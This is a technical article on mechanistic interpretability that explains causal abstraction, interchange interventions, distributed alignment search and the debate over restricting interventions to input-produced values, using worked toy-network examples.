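# Input-restricted interventions and faithful abstractions of neural networks

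## How interventions test what a neural network computes

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to describe the computation inside a trained neural network in terms a person can follow. Anyone with a network's weights can list every multiplication and addition it performs, but for a modern language model that list runs to billions of steps and gives a person almost no understanding of the network. Researchers therefore propose a short algorithm as a description of what the network does. They then need to determine when such an algorithm is a correct simplification of the network and when it is only a plausible but unsupported story, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat as a problem of faithfulness in *Causal Abstraction*.

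To test whether a neural network implements a particular algorithm, researchers usually change some of the numbers inside the network while it runs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides this procedure into three stages. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a causal model, searches for the parts of the network that might play the role of each variable, and then tests those parts by intervention. Researchers still disagree about which numbers the experimenter may write into the network. Some allow only numbers that the network itself produces on actual inputs, while others allow any numbers, and the same algorithm can pass the test under one rule and fail it under the other.

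### The network and the algorithm

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer turns the input into a vector of numbers, each later layer turns the previous vector into a new one, and the last layer turns the final vector into an output, typically a probability for each possible answer. The vector at an intermediate layer is called the hidden state, and its entries are called activations. In a plain layered network, the later layers depend on the input only through the hidden state, so overwriting part of that state changes the information they receive.

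A causal model consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and a rule that computes each variable from certain others, called its parents. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. An algorithm is also a causal model, but it has far fewer variables, and they have names a person can understand.

The standard small example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study relational reasoning in children and other primates. The input is four objects in two pairs. The right answer is True if the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False. An obvious algorithm for inputs x1 to x4 is:

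- B1 = [x1 = x2]
- B2 = [x3 = x4]
- C = [B1 = B2]

A bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and C is the output.

Other algorithms give the same output for every input. One computes B1 and does everything else in a single final step. Another only stores x1 and does all the comparisons at the end. Testing inputs and outputs can't distinguish the three algorithms, but changing an intermediate value can. An intervention does this by fixing a variable to a chosen value, discarding the rule that normally sets it, and letting the rest of the computation run.

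### One interchange intervention, step by step

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, built a small network by hand that solves the task when each object is a 0 or a 1. Its first hidden layer has four units, with values max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x1), max(0, x3 − x4) and max(0, x4 − x3). The first two units are both 0 when the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 when it does not. The last two do the same job for the second pair. Write p for the sum of the first two units and q for the sum of the last two. The remaining layers compute

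y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)),

and the network's answer is True when y is 0.

The hypothesis is that the first two units play the role of B1 and the last two play the role of B2. We can test the claim about B1 with a base input (1, 1, 0, 1) and a source input (1, 0, 0, 0).

1. Run the algorithm on the base. The first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0.
2. Run the algorithm on the source and note that B1 = 0 there.
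3. Run the algorithm on the base again, with B1 fixed to the 0 from the source. Now B1 and B2 agree, so C = 1. This is the prediction: the answer should flip from False to True.
4. Run the network on both inputs. The base gives the hidden state (0, 0, 0, 1), with y = 0.01 and the answer False. The source gives (1, 0, 0, 0).
5. Copy the first two units from the source into the base run. The hidden state becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), so p = q = 1 and y = 0. The answer flips to True, as predicted.

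Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. In the older technique of probing, they instead train a small classifier to read a variable from the hidden state. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, and Geiger, Lu and colleagues constructed a simple network where this happens. The interchange test does not have this weakness, because copying an activation that plays no part in the computation does not change the output.

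A single match is weak evidence, since a True-or-False answer is right half the time by luck. The standard measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Researchers can run every intervention for a toy problem, but they test a sample for anything larger. With three possible shapes in each of the four positions, there are 81 inputs. This gives 6,561 ordered choices of base and source for one variable, and 531,441 choices of a base and two sources for both variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that checks the whole set for another hand-built network.

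### Why correct answers are not enough

Interventions can reveal that a network doesn't follow a hypothesized algorithm even when it gives the right answer on every input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Boolean conjunction, where the correct answer is True exactly when both inputs are True. The algorithm stores the first input as V1 and the second as V2, then outputs "V1 and V2". The network has two hidden units, which are hypothesized to correspond to V1 and V2. With True as 1 and False as 0, unit 1 is 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and unit 2 is 0.05 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The network adds the units, subtracts 1 and answers True if the result is above zero.

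| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum minus 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

All four outputs are correct. Now suppose we copy unit 1 from the network's run on the source input (True, False) into its run on the base input (False, True). The algorithm takes V1 = True from the source, keeps V2 = True from the base, and predicts True. The network computes 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs False.

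There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two variables, so 32 interventions. The network gives the predicted output in 26 of them, which is an IIA of 81.25%. Four of the six misses produce exactly zero, which counts as False under the network's rule, and the other two produce −0.05.

The figure of 81.25% overstates the support for the hypothesis. In 24 of the 32 interventions the algorithm predicts False, and the network gets all of those right. In the eight where it predicts True, the network gets only two right, and in both of these the base and the source are the same input (True, True), so the copy changes nothing. The network fails on the other six because a unit that responds to its own input alone is slightly too weak to reach the threshold together with its partner. The network relies on the extra 0.05 that comes from the other input. Unit 1 therefore does not simply hold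 the value of the first input, although the network's correct answers are consistent with it doing so. Geiger, Wu and colleagues then adjusted the weights with one training step on an interchange intervention. The new network gives the same four answers as before and has an IIA of 100%.

The same gap appears in networks that nobody designed to show it. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on three-digit pictures in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, breaking the link between colour and shape, the networks' outputs differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. The researchers intervened on the input rather than on hidden states,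 but their results also show that perfect accuracy left open whether the networks used shape or colour.

### Alignment maps and distributed alignment search

So far each variable has had its own units. Trained networks rarely have this structure, and a test may fail only because the experimenter copied the wrong part of the hidden state. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a second conjunction network, whose hidden state is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The hidden state is about (−0.34, 0.94) on the input (False, True) and about (0.60, 1.28) on (True, True). The network adds the two units and answers True if the sum exceeds 1.8. Copying unit 1 from (True, True) into a run on (False, True) gives a sum of about 1.54, so the network answers False where the algorithm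 predicts True.

Suppose the experimenter rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees before copying. The two coordinates now exactly equal the first and second inputs, respectively. After the experimenter copies the first coordinate and rotates forward again, the hidden state is the one that (True, True) normally produces, with a sum of about 1.88 and the answer True. In these coordinates, the IIA is 100%, although the network is the same as in the previous test.

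An alignment map generalizes this rotation. It is an invertible function φ that re-expresses a hidden state in new coordinates, some of which belong to B1, some to B2 and some to neither variable. An intervention on B1 applies φ to the base and source hidden states, replaces the base's B1 coordinates with the source's, and applies the inverse of φ to convert the result back to ordinary activations. Since φ is invertible, changing coordinates loses no information.

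With a hand-built network one can work out φ on paper. For a trained network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it:

1. Choose a layer and fix a partition of the new coordinates, so many for each variable and the rest unassigned.
2. Draw a base input and a source input for each variable under test. Run the algorithm with the corresponding intervention and record its output as the label.
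3. Carry out the matching intervention on the network through the current φ, and use gradient descent to adjust φ so that the network gives the label a higher probability. The network's own weights stay frozen.
4. Measure IIA on base and source inputs that played no part in the training.

In the original version, φ is an orthogonal matrix, loosely called a rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied it to a three-layer network that they had trained on hierarchical equality until it made no errors. In the first hidden layer, the best map for the algorithm with B1 and B2 reached an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached at most 0.60, where chance is about 0.50. The published figures come from the pairs used in training, so they may partly reflect overfitting. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) later measured IIA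 on held-out pairs and found the same pattern with linear maps.

DAS can fail when φ is a rotation, even though step 3 trains φ to produce the predicted outputs. For the algorithm that only stores the first object, the score from the same search on the same trained network stayed near 0.50 in the first layer, and for the B1 and B2 algorithm it fell to about 0.50 in the third. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports another failure, using a variant of DAS to look for the carry digit in two versions of a language model doing four-digit arithmetic. On held-out problems, the swap produced the exact answer implied by the new carry in 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. Such a result is evidence against one variable at one place under one family of maps, and does not show that the model has no carry anywhere.

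Researchers also disagree about how much freedom φ should have. Even with φ limited to rotations, Geiger, Wu and colleagues got above-chance IIA on an untrained, random network once they made its hidden layer much larger than its input.

### What "faithful" means

Here, an algorithm is a faithful description of a network if interventions on the algorithm and the matching interventions on the network have matching effects. This relation is called causal abstraction. It requires more than giving the same answers, but more than one algorithm can satisfy it for the same network. For example, if a network carries both B1 and B2, an algorithm that computes B1 and does the rest in one step is also faithful, though less informative than one that computes both. On the trained equality networks, DAS gave this simpler algorithm scores of up to 0.99.

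In practice the relation rarely holds perfectly, and researchers report IIA as a matter of degree. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, likewise describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness. This is reasonable near 100%, but an average in the middle of the scale can mislead, as the first conjunction network suggested. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model to evaluate formulas of the form "(o1 and o2) or o3", and found a place in the network that matched the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. The successes came mostly from inputs on which "o1 and o2" was false, where the answer is simply o3. A feature that tracked only o3 could match the final answer on those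 inputs but would fail on the rest.

A score also depends on which interventions go into it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines abstraction relative to a given dataset of input pairs. The DAS paper defines it over every intervention on the network, then tests it with interchange interventions, whose values all come from actual runs. This difference can change whether an algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network. For example, the algorithm agrees with the hand-built equality network under every interchange intervention. With the base (1, 1, 0, 1), however, we can set the first two units to (300, 0), values that no input of zeros and ones produces. If unequal units still mean B1 = 0, the algorithm predicts True, but the network computes |300 − 1| − 0.99 × 301 = 1.01 and answers False.

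An intervention that copies values from actual runs can still create a hidden state that no input produces. The failed swap in the first conjunction network created the state (0.45, 0.50), where each number came from a real input but no input gives both together. Excluding absurd values like the 300, on the grounds that they reveal nothing about how the network works, would therefore not exclude every unfamiliar state. Anyone who calls an algorithm faithful has to decide which values an intervention may use.

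## How the allowed interventions change the verdict

In the theory of causal abstraction, a causal model includes a set of allowed interventions, the ones the researcher cares about. An example in *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows how much can depend on this set. In one model, a binary variable X2 copies another binary variable X1. In a second model, X1 and X2 have separate causes and neither affects the other. Suppose the only interventions allowed in the first model set X1 alone, and the only ones allowed in the second set both variables to the same value. In either model, every allowed intervention then leaves X1 and X2 at the chosen value. Under an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, each model is an exact transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 only in the first.

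That definition let the researcher choose freely which intervention on one model corresponds to which on the other. In Beckers and Halpern's definitions, a map between the states of the two models determines this instead.

### τ-abstraction and strong abstraction

A function τ translates states of the network L into states of the algorithm H, where a state is a list of values for all of a model's variables. To find the counterpart of an intervention on L, we translate every state of L that has the values the intervention fixes. If the result is exactly the set of states of H in which certain variables have certain values, the counterpart is the intervention that fixes those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention on L has no counterpart.

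H is a τ-abstraction of L if three conditions hold:

1. Every state of H is the translation of some state of L.
2. For every input and every allowed intervention on L, running L and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the input and running H with the counterpart intervention.
3. The allowed interventions on H are exactly the counterparts of the allowed interventions on L.

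Condition 2, the main requirement, covers every variable of the algorithm, whereas interchange intervention accuracy covers only the output. When applying the definition to networks, Sutter and colleagues also require that the network and the algorithm take the same inputs, and that the network's answer be the output it assigns the highest probability.

Strong abstraction is τ-abstraction with the largest possible sets of allowed interventions. These sets include every intervention on the algorithm and every intervention on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

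In an example from Beckers and Halpern, the low-level model has an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the high-level model has its kinetic energy, mv²/2, and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Suppose v, h and m are all 1, so the energies are 0.5 and 9.81. If an experimenter doubles the mass, both energies double. But an object of mass 2 can have any combination of energies, depending on its velocity and height, so the high-level counterpart of setting the mass to 2 is to do nothing. The high-level model therefore predicts no change, and strong abstraction fails. If the experimenter may only set velocity, height and mass all together, the same map between the two models is a τ-abstraction.

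Strong abstraction can also fail because some high-level intervention has no low-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels and a high-level model with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Setting the upper count to 5,000 makes every pixel in the upper half black, including the 2,500 that are also in the left half. The left count then can't be lower than 2,500, though the high-level intervention should leave it free to take any value.

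To avoid overlaps of this kind, we can give each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and translate each group separately. In the equality network, for example, the first two units could stand for B1 and the last two for B2. Beckers and Halpern call a strong abstraction with this structure constructive. They conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, given some minor technical conditions, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) has since described strong abstractions that are not constructive.

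Nobody can check condition 2 exhaustively for a large network if all values are allowed. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls this unrealistic for deep networks, because the equation would have to hold for every input and every possible setting of the neurons in each group.

### Input-restricted interventions

Sutter and colleagues define a weaker relation, input-restricted abstraction, which they consider the one machine learning researchers typically use. It is strong abstraction with interventions on both the network and the algorithm limited to input-restricted ones. An intervention is input-restricted if the value it writes comes from a run on an actual input. The definition is recursive because that run may itself contain earlier input-restricted interventions.

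The recursive clause can considerably enlarge the set of values we may write. Suppose we want to intervene on the sum of the two hidden units minus 1 in the first conjunction network from the previous section. The four inputs give 0.05, −0.50, −0.45 and −1, and without the recursive clause we may write only these values. But copying unit 1 from (True, False) into a run on (False, True) gives −0.05, which no input produces by itself. The recursive clause lets us record this number and write it into a new run. Each unit can take four values, and the 16 combinations give ten different results, so the clause raises the number of permitted values from four to ten. An arbitrary intervention could use any real number.

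Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make the same distinction in different terms. A simple interchange intervention takes its values from undisturbed runs, while a recursive one may take them from runs that already contain interchange interventions.

Strong abstraction implies input-restricted abstraction, at least when each variable has its own group of units. Suppose condition 2 holds for every intervention, and we copy a group's value from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Condition 2 also holds with no intervention, so the group's value on the source input translates into the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input. Copying in the network therefore corresponds to copying in the algorithm, and the results match because condition 2 covers every intervention. The same argument works for values from runs with earlier interventions. The reverse implication fails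 because agreement on a limited set of values doesn't constrain what the network does at other values.

Sutter and colleagues arrange these definitions along two axes. The first is how much freedom the translation has. In order of increasing freedom, it can use separate groups of neurons, groups of coordinates after a linear alignment map, or groups of coordinates after any invertible map. The second is which interventions count. Loosening either requirement makes the relation easier to satisfy. Constructive abstraction with all interventions is the strictest combination. They prove that the loosest, which combines input-restricted interventions with any invertible map, holds under certain assumptions between any algorithm and any network that solves the task.

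*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a related notion called interchange abstraction. Each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables, and an experimenter may fix several groups at once, each to its value on a different source input. These values must come from runs without interventions, so the definition has no recursive clause. Lorenz and Tull show that interchange abstraction is exactly the condition for constructive abstraction, checked only at such values, so every constructive abstraction is also an interchange abstraction. They offer the weaker relation because using only values that the model produces may be more natural for neural networks, and because a researcher may be unable to check any others in practice. For distributed representations, they first apply an invertible change of coordinates and then require interchange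 abstraction in the new coordinates.

### A network that passes one test and fails the other

In the hand-built equality network of Geiger, Harding and Icard, one of the two relations holds and the other fails. As before, p is the sum of the first two hidden units and q the sum of the last two, and the network answers True when |p − q| − 0.99(p + q) is at most 0. The translation sets B1 to 1 if the first two units are equal, and B2 to 1 if the last two are equal.

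On inputs of zeros and ones, the first two units can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the same goes for the last two. Each of the 256 ways to choose a base and a source for B1 leads to one of nine hidden states. In all nine, p and q are each 0 or 1, so the first four rows of the following table cover every case.

| First two units | Last two units | B1, B2 | Algorithm | \|p − q\| − 0.99(p + q) | Network |
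|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal, p = 0 | equal, q = 0 | 1, 1 | True | 0 | True |
| unequal, p = 1 | equal, q = 0 | 0, 1 | False | 0.01 | False |
| equal, p = 0 | unequal, q = 1 | 1, 0 | False | 0.01 | False |
| unequal, p = 1 | unequal, q = 1 | 0, 0 | True | −1.98 | True |
| (1, 1), so p = 2 | (0, 0), so q = 0 | 1, 1 | True | 0.02 | False |

The match is exact in the first four rows, so the algorithm is an input-restricted abstraction of the network. In the last row, an experimenter has set the first two units to (1, 1), which no input produces. The translation maps this setting to both pairs being equal, so the algorithm outputs True, but the network outputs False.

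If p is the larger sum and neither sum is negative, the condition p − q ≤ 0.99(p + q) simplifies to p ≤ 199q. The network therefore outputs True when the larger sum is at most 199 times the smaller. This is equivalent to checking whether p and q are equal only because every input makes each sum 0 or 1.

A different translation can correct the prediction for (1, 1) with (0, 0), but no translation of these groups works for all values. The prediction is right if we set B1 to 1 when p = 0 and to 0 otherwise, which agrees with the original translation on every value that inputs produce. But suppose the first two units are (0.001, 0). If the last two are (0, 0), the network computes 0.001 − 0.00099 = 0.00001 and answers False. If the last two are (1, 0), it computes 0.999 − 0.99099 = 0.00801 and again answers False. In the algorithm, changing B2 changes the answer whatever value B1 has, so (0.001,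 0) can't be translated as either value of B1.

This second failure is harder to dismiss than the example with 300 in the previous section, because (0.001, 0) is very close to the natural value (0, 0). A rule against extreme activations would not exclude this value.

### How partial maps exclude the failures

Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless call the algorithm a constructive abstraction of this network. Their definition, unlike that of Beckers and Halpern, allows partial maps, which are functions that may be undefined at some points. If the map for B1 is undefined at (1, 1) or (0.001, 0), then setting those activations has no counterpart in the algorithm, and the result doesn't have to meet any condition under the definition. They also consider only interventions on whole groups of units, which avoids the problem caused by changing the mass alone.

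A researcher can't save a hypothesis by leaving the maps undefined at an inconvenient value that some input produces. Geiger, Harding and Icard explain why in a footnote. Every input to the algorithm must have a counterpart among the network's inputs, so running the network on an input is itself an intervention that the definition covers, and the maps must have a value at every hidden state that results. The definition therefore covers every interchange intervention, and a similar argument covers the recursive ones. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues explicitly count the required equation as false if a run ends in a state where the map has no value.

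A partial map must cover the values that inputs produce, but it can cover more. For the equality network, suppose the map for B1 is defined whenever the first two units are non-negative and their sum is either 0 or between 1 and 199. It gives 1 if the sum is 0 and 0 otherwise, and B2 has the same map. The network outputs True if both sums are 0 and False if exactly one is 0. It also outputs True if both are positive, because any two positive sums in this range are within a factor of 199 of each other. The algorithm is therefore exact on infinitely many hidden states that no input produces, including those whose first two units are (1, 1), though not on all hidden states.

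Geiger, Lu and colleagues used a partial map as early as 2021, in a proof that an algorithm for addition abstracts a small network. They represented each input digit by ten binary entries, exactly one of which was 1, and their map had no value for entries with two 1s or none. They also limited the interventions on the algorithm to those that fix at least the three input digits. A researcher can thus narrow the claim by restricting the map, the list of interventions, or both.

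### Three degrees of restriction

"Only values that inputs produce" can mean that each part of the hidden state comes from an actual input, or that the complete state does. Allowing arbitrary interventions is a third rule. The following hidden states from the two networks show how the three rules differ.

| Hidden state | Any value | Each part from some input | Complete state natural |
|---|---|---|---|
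| (1, 0, 0, 1) in the equality network | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| (0.45, 0.50) in the conjunction network | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) in the equality network | allowed | excluded, if pairs of units stay together | excluded |

The two networks differ because their units depend on the input in different ways. In the equality network, the first pair of units depends only on the first pair of objects and the last pair only on the last, and the inputs include every combination of objects. So if we take the two halves of the hidden state from different inputs, some input always produces the combined state. In the conjunction network, each unit depends on both inputs, so combining units from two runs may give a hidden state that no input produces.

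The entry for (1, 1, 0, 0) is conditional because the middle rule depends on what counts as a part. Unit 1 has the value 1 when the first two objects are (1, 0), and unit 2 has the value 1 when they are (0, 1). If an experimenter may copy units one at a time, each 1 can come from a different actual input, so the state is allowed. The exact match in the equality network depends on copying units in pairs.

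An alignment map also changes what counts as a part, because the experimenter copies coordinates rather than units. In the rotated conjunction network of the previous section, copying unit 1 from (True, True) into a run on (False, True) gives the state (0.60, 0.94), which no input produces. Copying the first rotated coordinate between the same two runs gives the state that (True, True) normally produces. Both procedures satisfy the middle rule, since they use only values from actual inputs, so the rule alone does not determine which hidden states a test will produce.

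*Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) lists many kinds of values that researchers have used in practice, including vectors of zeros, slightly perturbed copies of the original vector, projections that remove whatever a linear probe can detect, and values from other inputs. A method's name does not show which rule the method satisfies. Setting the first two units of the equality network to zero sets B1 to 1 rather than deleting it, because (0, 0) is a natural value. Adding only 0.001 to one of those zeros produces the value that no translation can interpret.

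### What is left when the complete state is natural

Requiring the complete state to be natural rules out any concern about unfamiliar states, but it also limits what an intervention can show. Let h(x) be the complete hidden state at some layer on input x, and let g be the rest of the network, so that the output on x is g(h(x)). An intervention at this layer replaces the hidden state by some state s, and the output becomes g(s). If s is natural, some input x″ produces it, so s = h(x″). The output is then

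g(s) = g(h(x″)),

which is the network's ordinary output on x″. The base input has dropped out. We could have obtained the same output by running the network on x″ without intervening.

The derivation requires the complete state, which is everything through which the input can affect the later computation. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, the hidden state at a layer contains a vector for each position in the text. Copying the vector at only one position leaves the others as they were in the base run, so the combined state may not be natural even though the copied vector is.

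The previous section's interchange intervention on the equality network is an example. It created the hidden state (1, 0, 0, 1), which the input (1, 0, 0, 1) also produces, so running the network on that input gives True, as the intervention did. The same holds for every swap of whole pairs in this network, since all nine possible states are natural. Someone who recorded the hidden state and the answer for each of the 16 inputs could therefore calculate the network's perfect IIA without intervening.

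Such a test can still reject a wrong hypothesis. Suppose a researcher believes that the first two units stand for B2. With base (1, 1, 0, 1) and source (1, 1, 0, 0), the algorithm keeps B1 = 1 from the base, takes B2 = 1 from the source and predicts True. The first two units are (0, 0) in both runs, so copying them changes nothing and the network still answers False. The hypothesis fails even though the hidden state is natural. The evidence against it comes from knowing which input the edited state belongs to, and a record of hidden states on ordinary runs already contains that information.

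If the network answers every input correctly, its output after the intervention is the right answer for x″. The hypothesis passes when the algorithm, with its own variable fixed, predicts that answer. The result does not depend on anything else about how the later layers respond to hidden states.

To get an output that ordinary runs cannot produce, an experimenter has to create a state that no input produces. The swap in the conjunction network created such a state, (0.45, 0.50).

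## The case for using only values that inputs produce

A researcher who accepts recombined states such as (0.45, 0.50) can still refuse to write values such as 300 or 0.001 into a network. They can argue that an algorithm describes how the network gets from its inputs to its answers, so a test should use only values that occur somewhere in that process. Training shapes a network's behaviour on the hidden states that training inputs produce. Its response to other values is largely a side effect of that training, so test results for those values need not count for or against the algorithm.

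### More than a convenience

Sutter and colleagues restrict interventions to values that inputs produce because the full sets of interventions "may be hard to analyse in practice". If this were the only reason, the restricted test would just be an easier substitute for the full test, and anyone whose network is small enough for the full test should prefer it. Ease of sampling doesn't justify the restriction either, because a random number generator can supply arbitrary hidden states as easily as a researcher can draw pairs of inputs from a dataset and run them.

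In an interchange intervention, the network's value and the algorithm's value correspond because both come from the same source input. Erik Jenner and co-authors explain in a comparison of several testing methods that this saves the researcher from having to write down a map from hidden values to the algorithm's values. A random vector has no source input, so the researcher needs such a map to know what the algorithm predicts.

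Writing the map takes more work, and the map also has to be correct. At values that no input produces, there may be nothing to check it against. For example, the two translations of B1 in the equality network match on every value that inputs produce but differ on (1, 1).

Geiger, Harding and Icard's account of representation can turn this into an argument of principle. They give three conditions for a hidden value to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and it can misrepresent the property. An interchange intervention creates a deliberate misrepresentation by setting B2 to "different" when the two objects match, which makes the output wrong in a predictable way. We can call this a misrepresentation because the same value means "different" on other inputs. A value that no input produces doesn't get a meaning this way, so a defender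 of the restriction can say that it represents nothing and that the algorithm makes no prediction about it.

This argument is good but not decisive, because Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a value's meaning also depends on its downstream effects. In the equality network, the effects of (0.001, 0) match B1 = 0 in one context and B1 = 1 in another. A defender of the restriction concludes that the value has no meaning, while an opponent concludes that the network isn't really computing B1.

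### A right answer from a unit that inputs never activate

Arbitrary values can also cause the opposite error, in which an intervention gives the predicted answer by a route that the network never uses on inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) constructed a small example of this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, using mean-difference patching. In this common technique, a researcher takes the difference between the average hidden states of two classes and adds it to a hidden state of one class to turn it into the other.

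The hidden state has four entries, h1 to h4. The next layer has three units:

- u1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
- u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)
- u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The score is u1 + u2 + u3, and the network answers A if the score is above zero and B otherwise. Inputs produce two hidden states for each class. The class-A states average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the class-B states average (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the researcher adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B state.

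| State | h1 to h4 | u1, u2, u3 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | A |

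Both patched states flip to A, so a researcher who looks only at outputs would record two successes. In case 1, the whole score comes from u3, which is zero on all four natural states. The units that normally detect class A, u1 and u2, remain inactive. Grant and colleagues call a component like u3 a hidden pathway, meaning that it is inactive on every natural state in a given context, but an intervention can activate it and so change the network's behaviour.

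In case 2, the patched state is also unnatural, but it gives u1, u2 and u3 the same values as the first class-A state, so the rest of the network processes both states identically. Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating an unnatural circuit, but this is true only in case 1. A rule against unnatural values would exclude both interventions, even though the one in case 2 does no harm.

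As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest blend of the two class-A states, and it no longer gives the answer A. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural part of the state caused the flip. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the check also cancels the flip in case 2, where u3 played no part. For both patched states, the nearest blend is the average of the class-A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network scores as zero and puts in class B. Switching off u3 is a more direct test, and it cancels only the first flip.

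An input-restricted experiment on the same network avoids the problem if the researcher copies h1 and h2 together. Their sum is then at most 1, h3 is always 1 and h4 is never negative, so u3 cannot become active. Copying the pair from either class-A state into either class-B state gives the answer A in all four combinations, through u1 and u2. If the researcher copies h1 and h2 separately, from different class-A states, the resulting state can be (1, 1, 1, 0), which fully activates u3. As in the equality network, the protection depends on copying the right entries together.

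### A change that stays hidden until the context changes

An intervention that uses a hidden pathway can pass every test in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues show this by adding a third class, C, to their network, along with a number v that depends on the context. The network now gives the answer with the highest of three scores, and ties go to the earlier letter:

- A: u1 + u2 + 0.5·u3
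- B: 0.25
- C: u3 + v − 1

| State | Score for A | Score for B | C when v = 0 | Answer | C when v = 0.9 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 | A | −0.1 | A |
| A, case 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | A | −0.1 | A |
| B, either case | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | B | −0.1 | B |
| B, case 1, patched | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | A | 0.4 | C |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 | A | −0.1 | A |

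When v is 0, the first patched state gets the same scores for A and B as a real class-A state, and C is far behind. When v is 0.9, the network still classifies every natural state correctly, but it classifies the patched state as C. The same happens for any v above 0.75 and up to 1.25. The patch had already activated u3, which also feeds into class C, but this didn't change the classification until the context raised C's score. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change.

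A researcher would have to test every context to rule out such changes, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible. They recommend that researchers vary the context and report how far their interventions depart from natural states. A defender of the restriction would add that avoiding activating u3 is easier than searching for every effect it might have.

### Hidden pathways in language models

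Grant and colleagues chose their weights to make the point, so their example doesn't show how often hidden pathways matter in trained networks. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied this in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Because nobody knows in advance which pathways in a real model are hidden, they planted some. Each planted unit had a threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt reached, so it stayed inactive on all of them. After an intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the planted units off and see whether the answer changed back.

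One task was to continue a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen trained DAS on the models containing the planted units. For three of their four kinds of pathway, the planted units supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81 to 100% of the successful interventions. DAS takes its values from actual runs, so restricting interventions to such values does not prevent an experiment from using hidden pathways when a search can choose the coordinates.

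The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen reran successful interventions while holding later neurons within the range they show on natural runs with the same answer. They counted a success as dependent on abnormal activity if this removed more than a typical decision margin. At most 0.8% of successes with standard methods met this criterion, and at most 0.2% with mean-difference patching. However, on the planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94% of the cases in which single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was abnormal.

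So the failure in the toy network seems rare on simple grammatical tasks, at least when we look at single neurons. This weakens the practical case for restriction more than the case in principle. In the planted models, the outputs alone did not show which successes were false, and an ordinary model has no planted units that a researcher could switch off to check.

### Causal scrubbing

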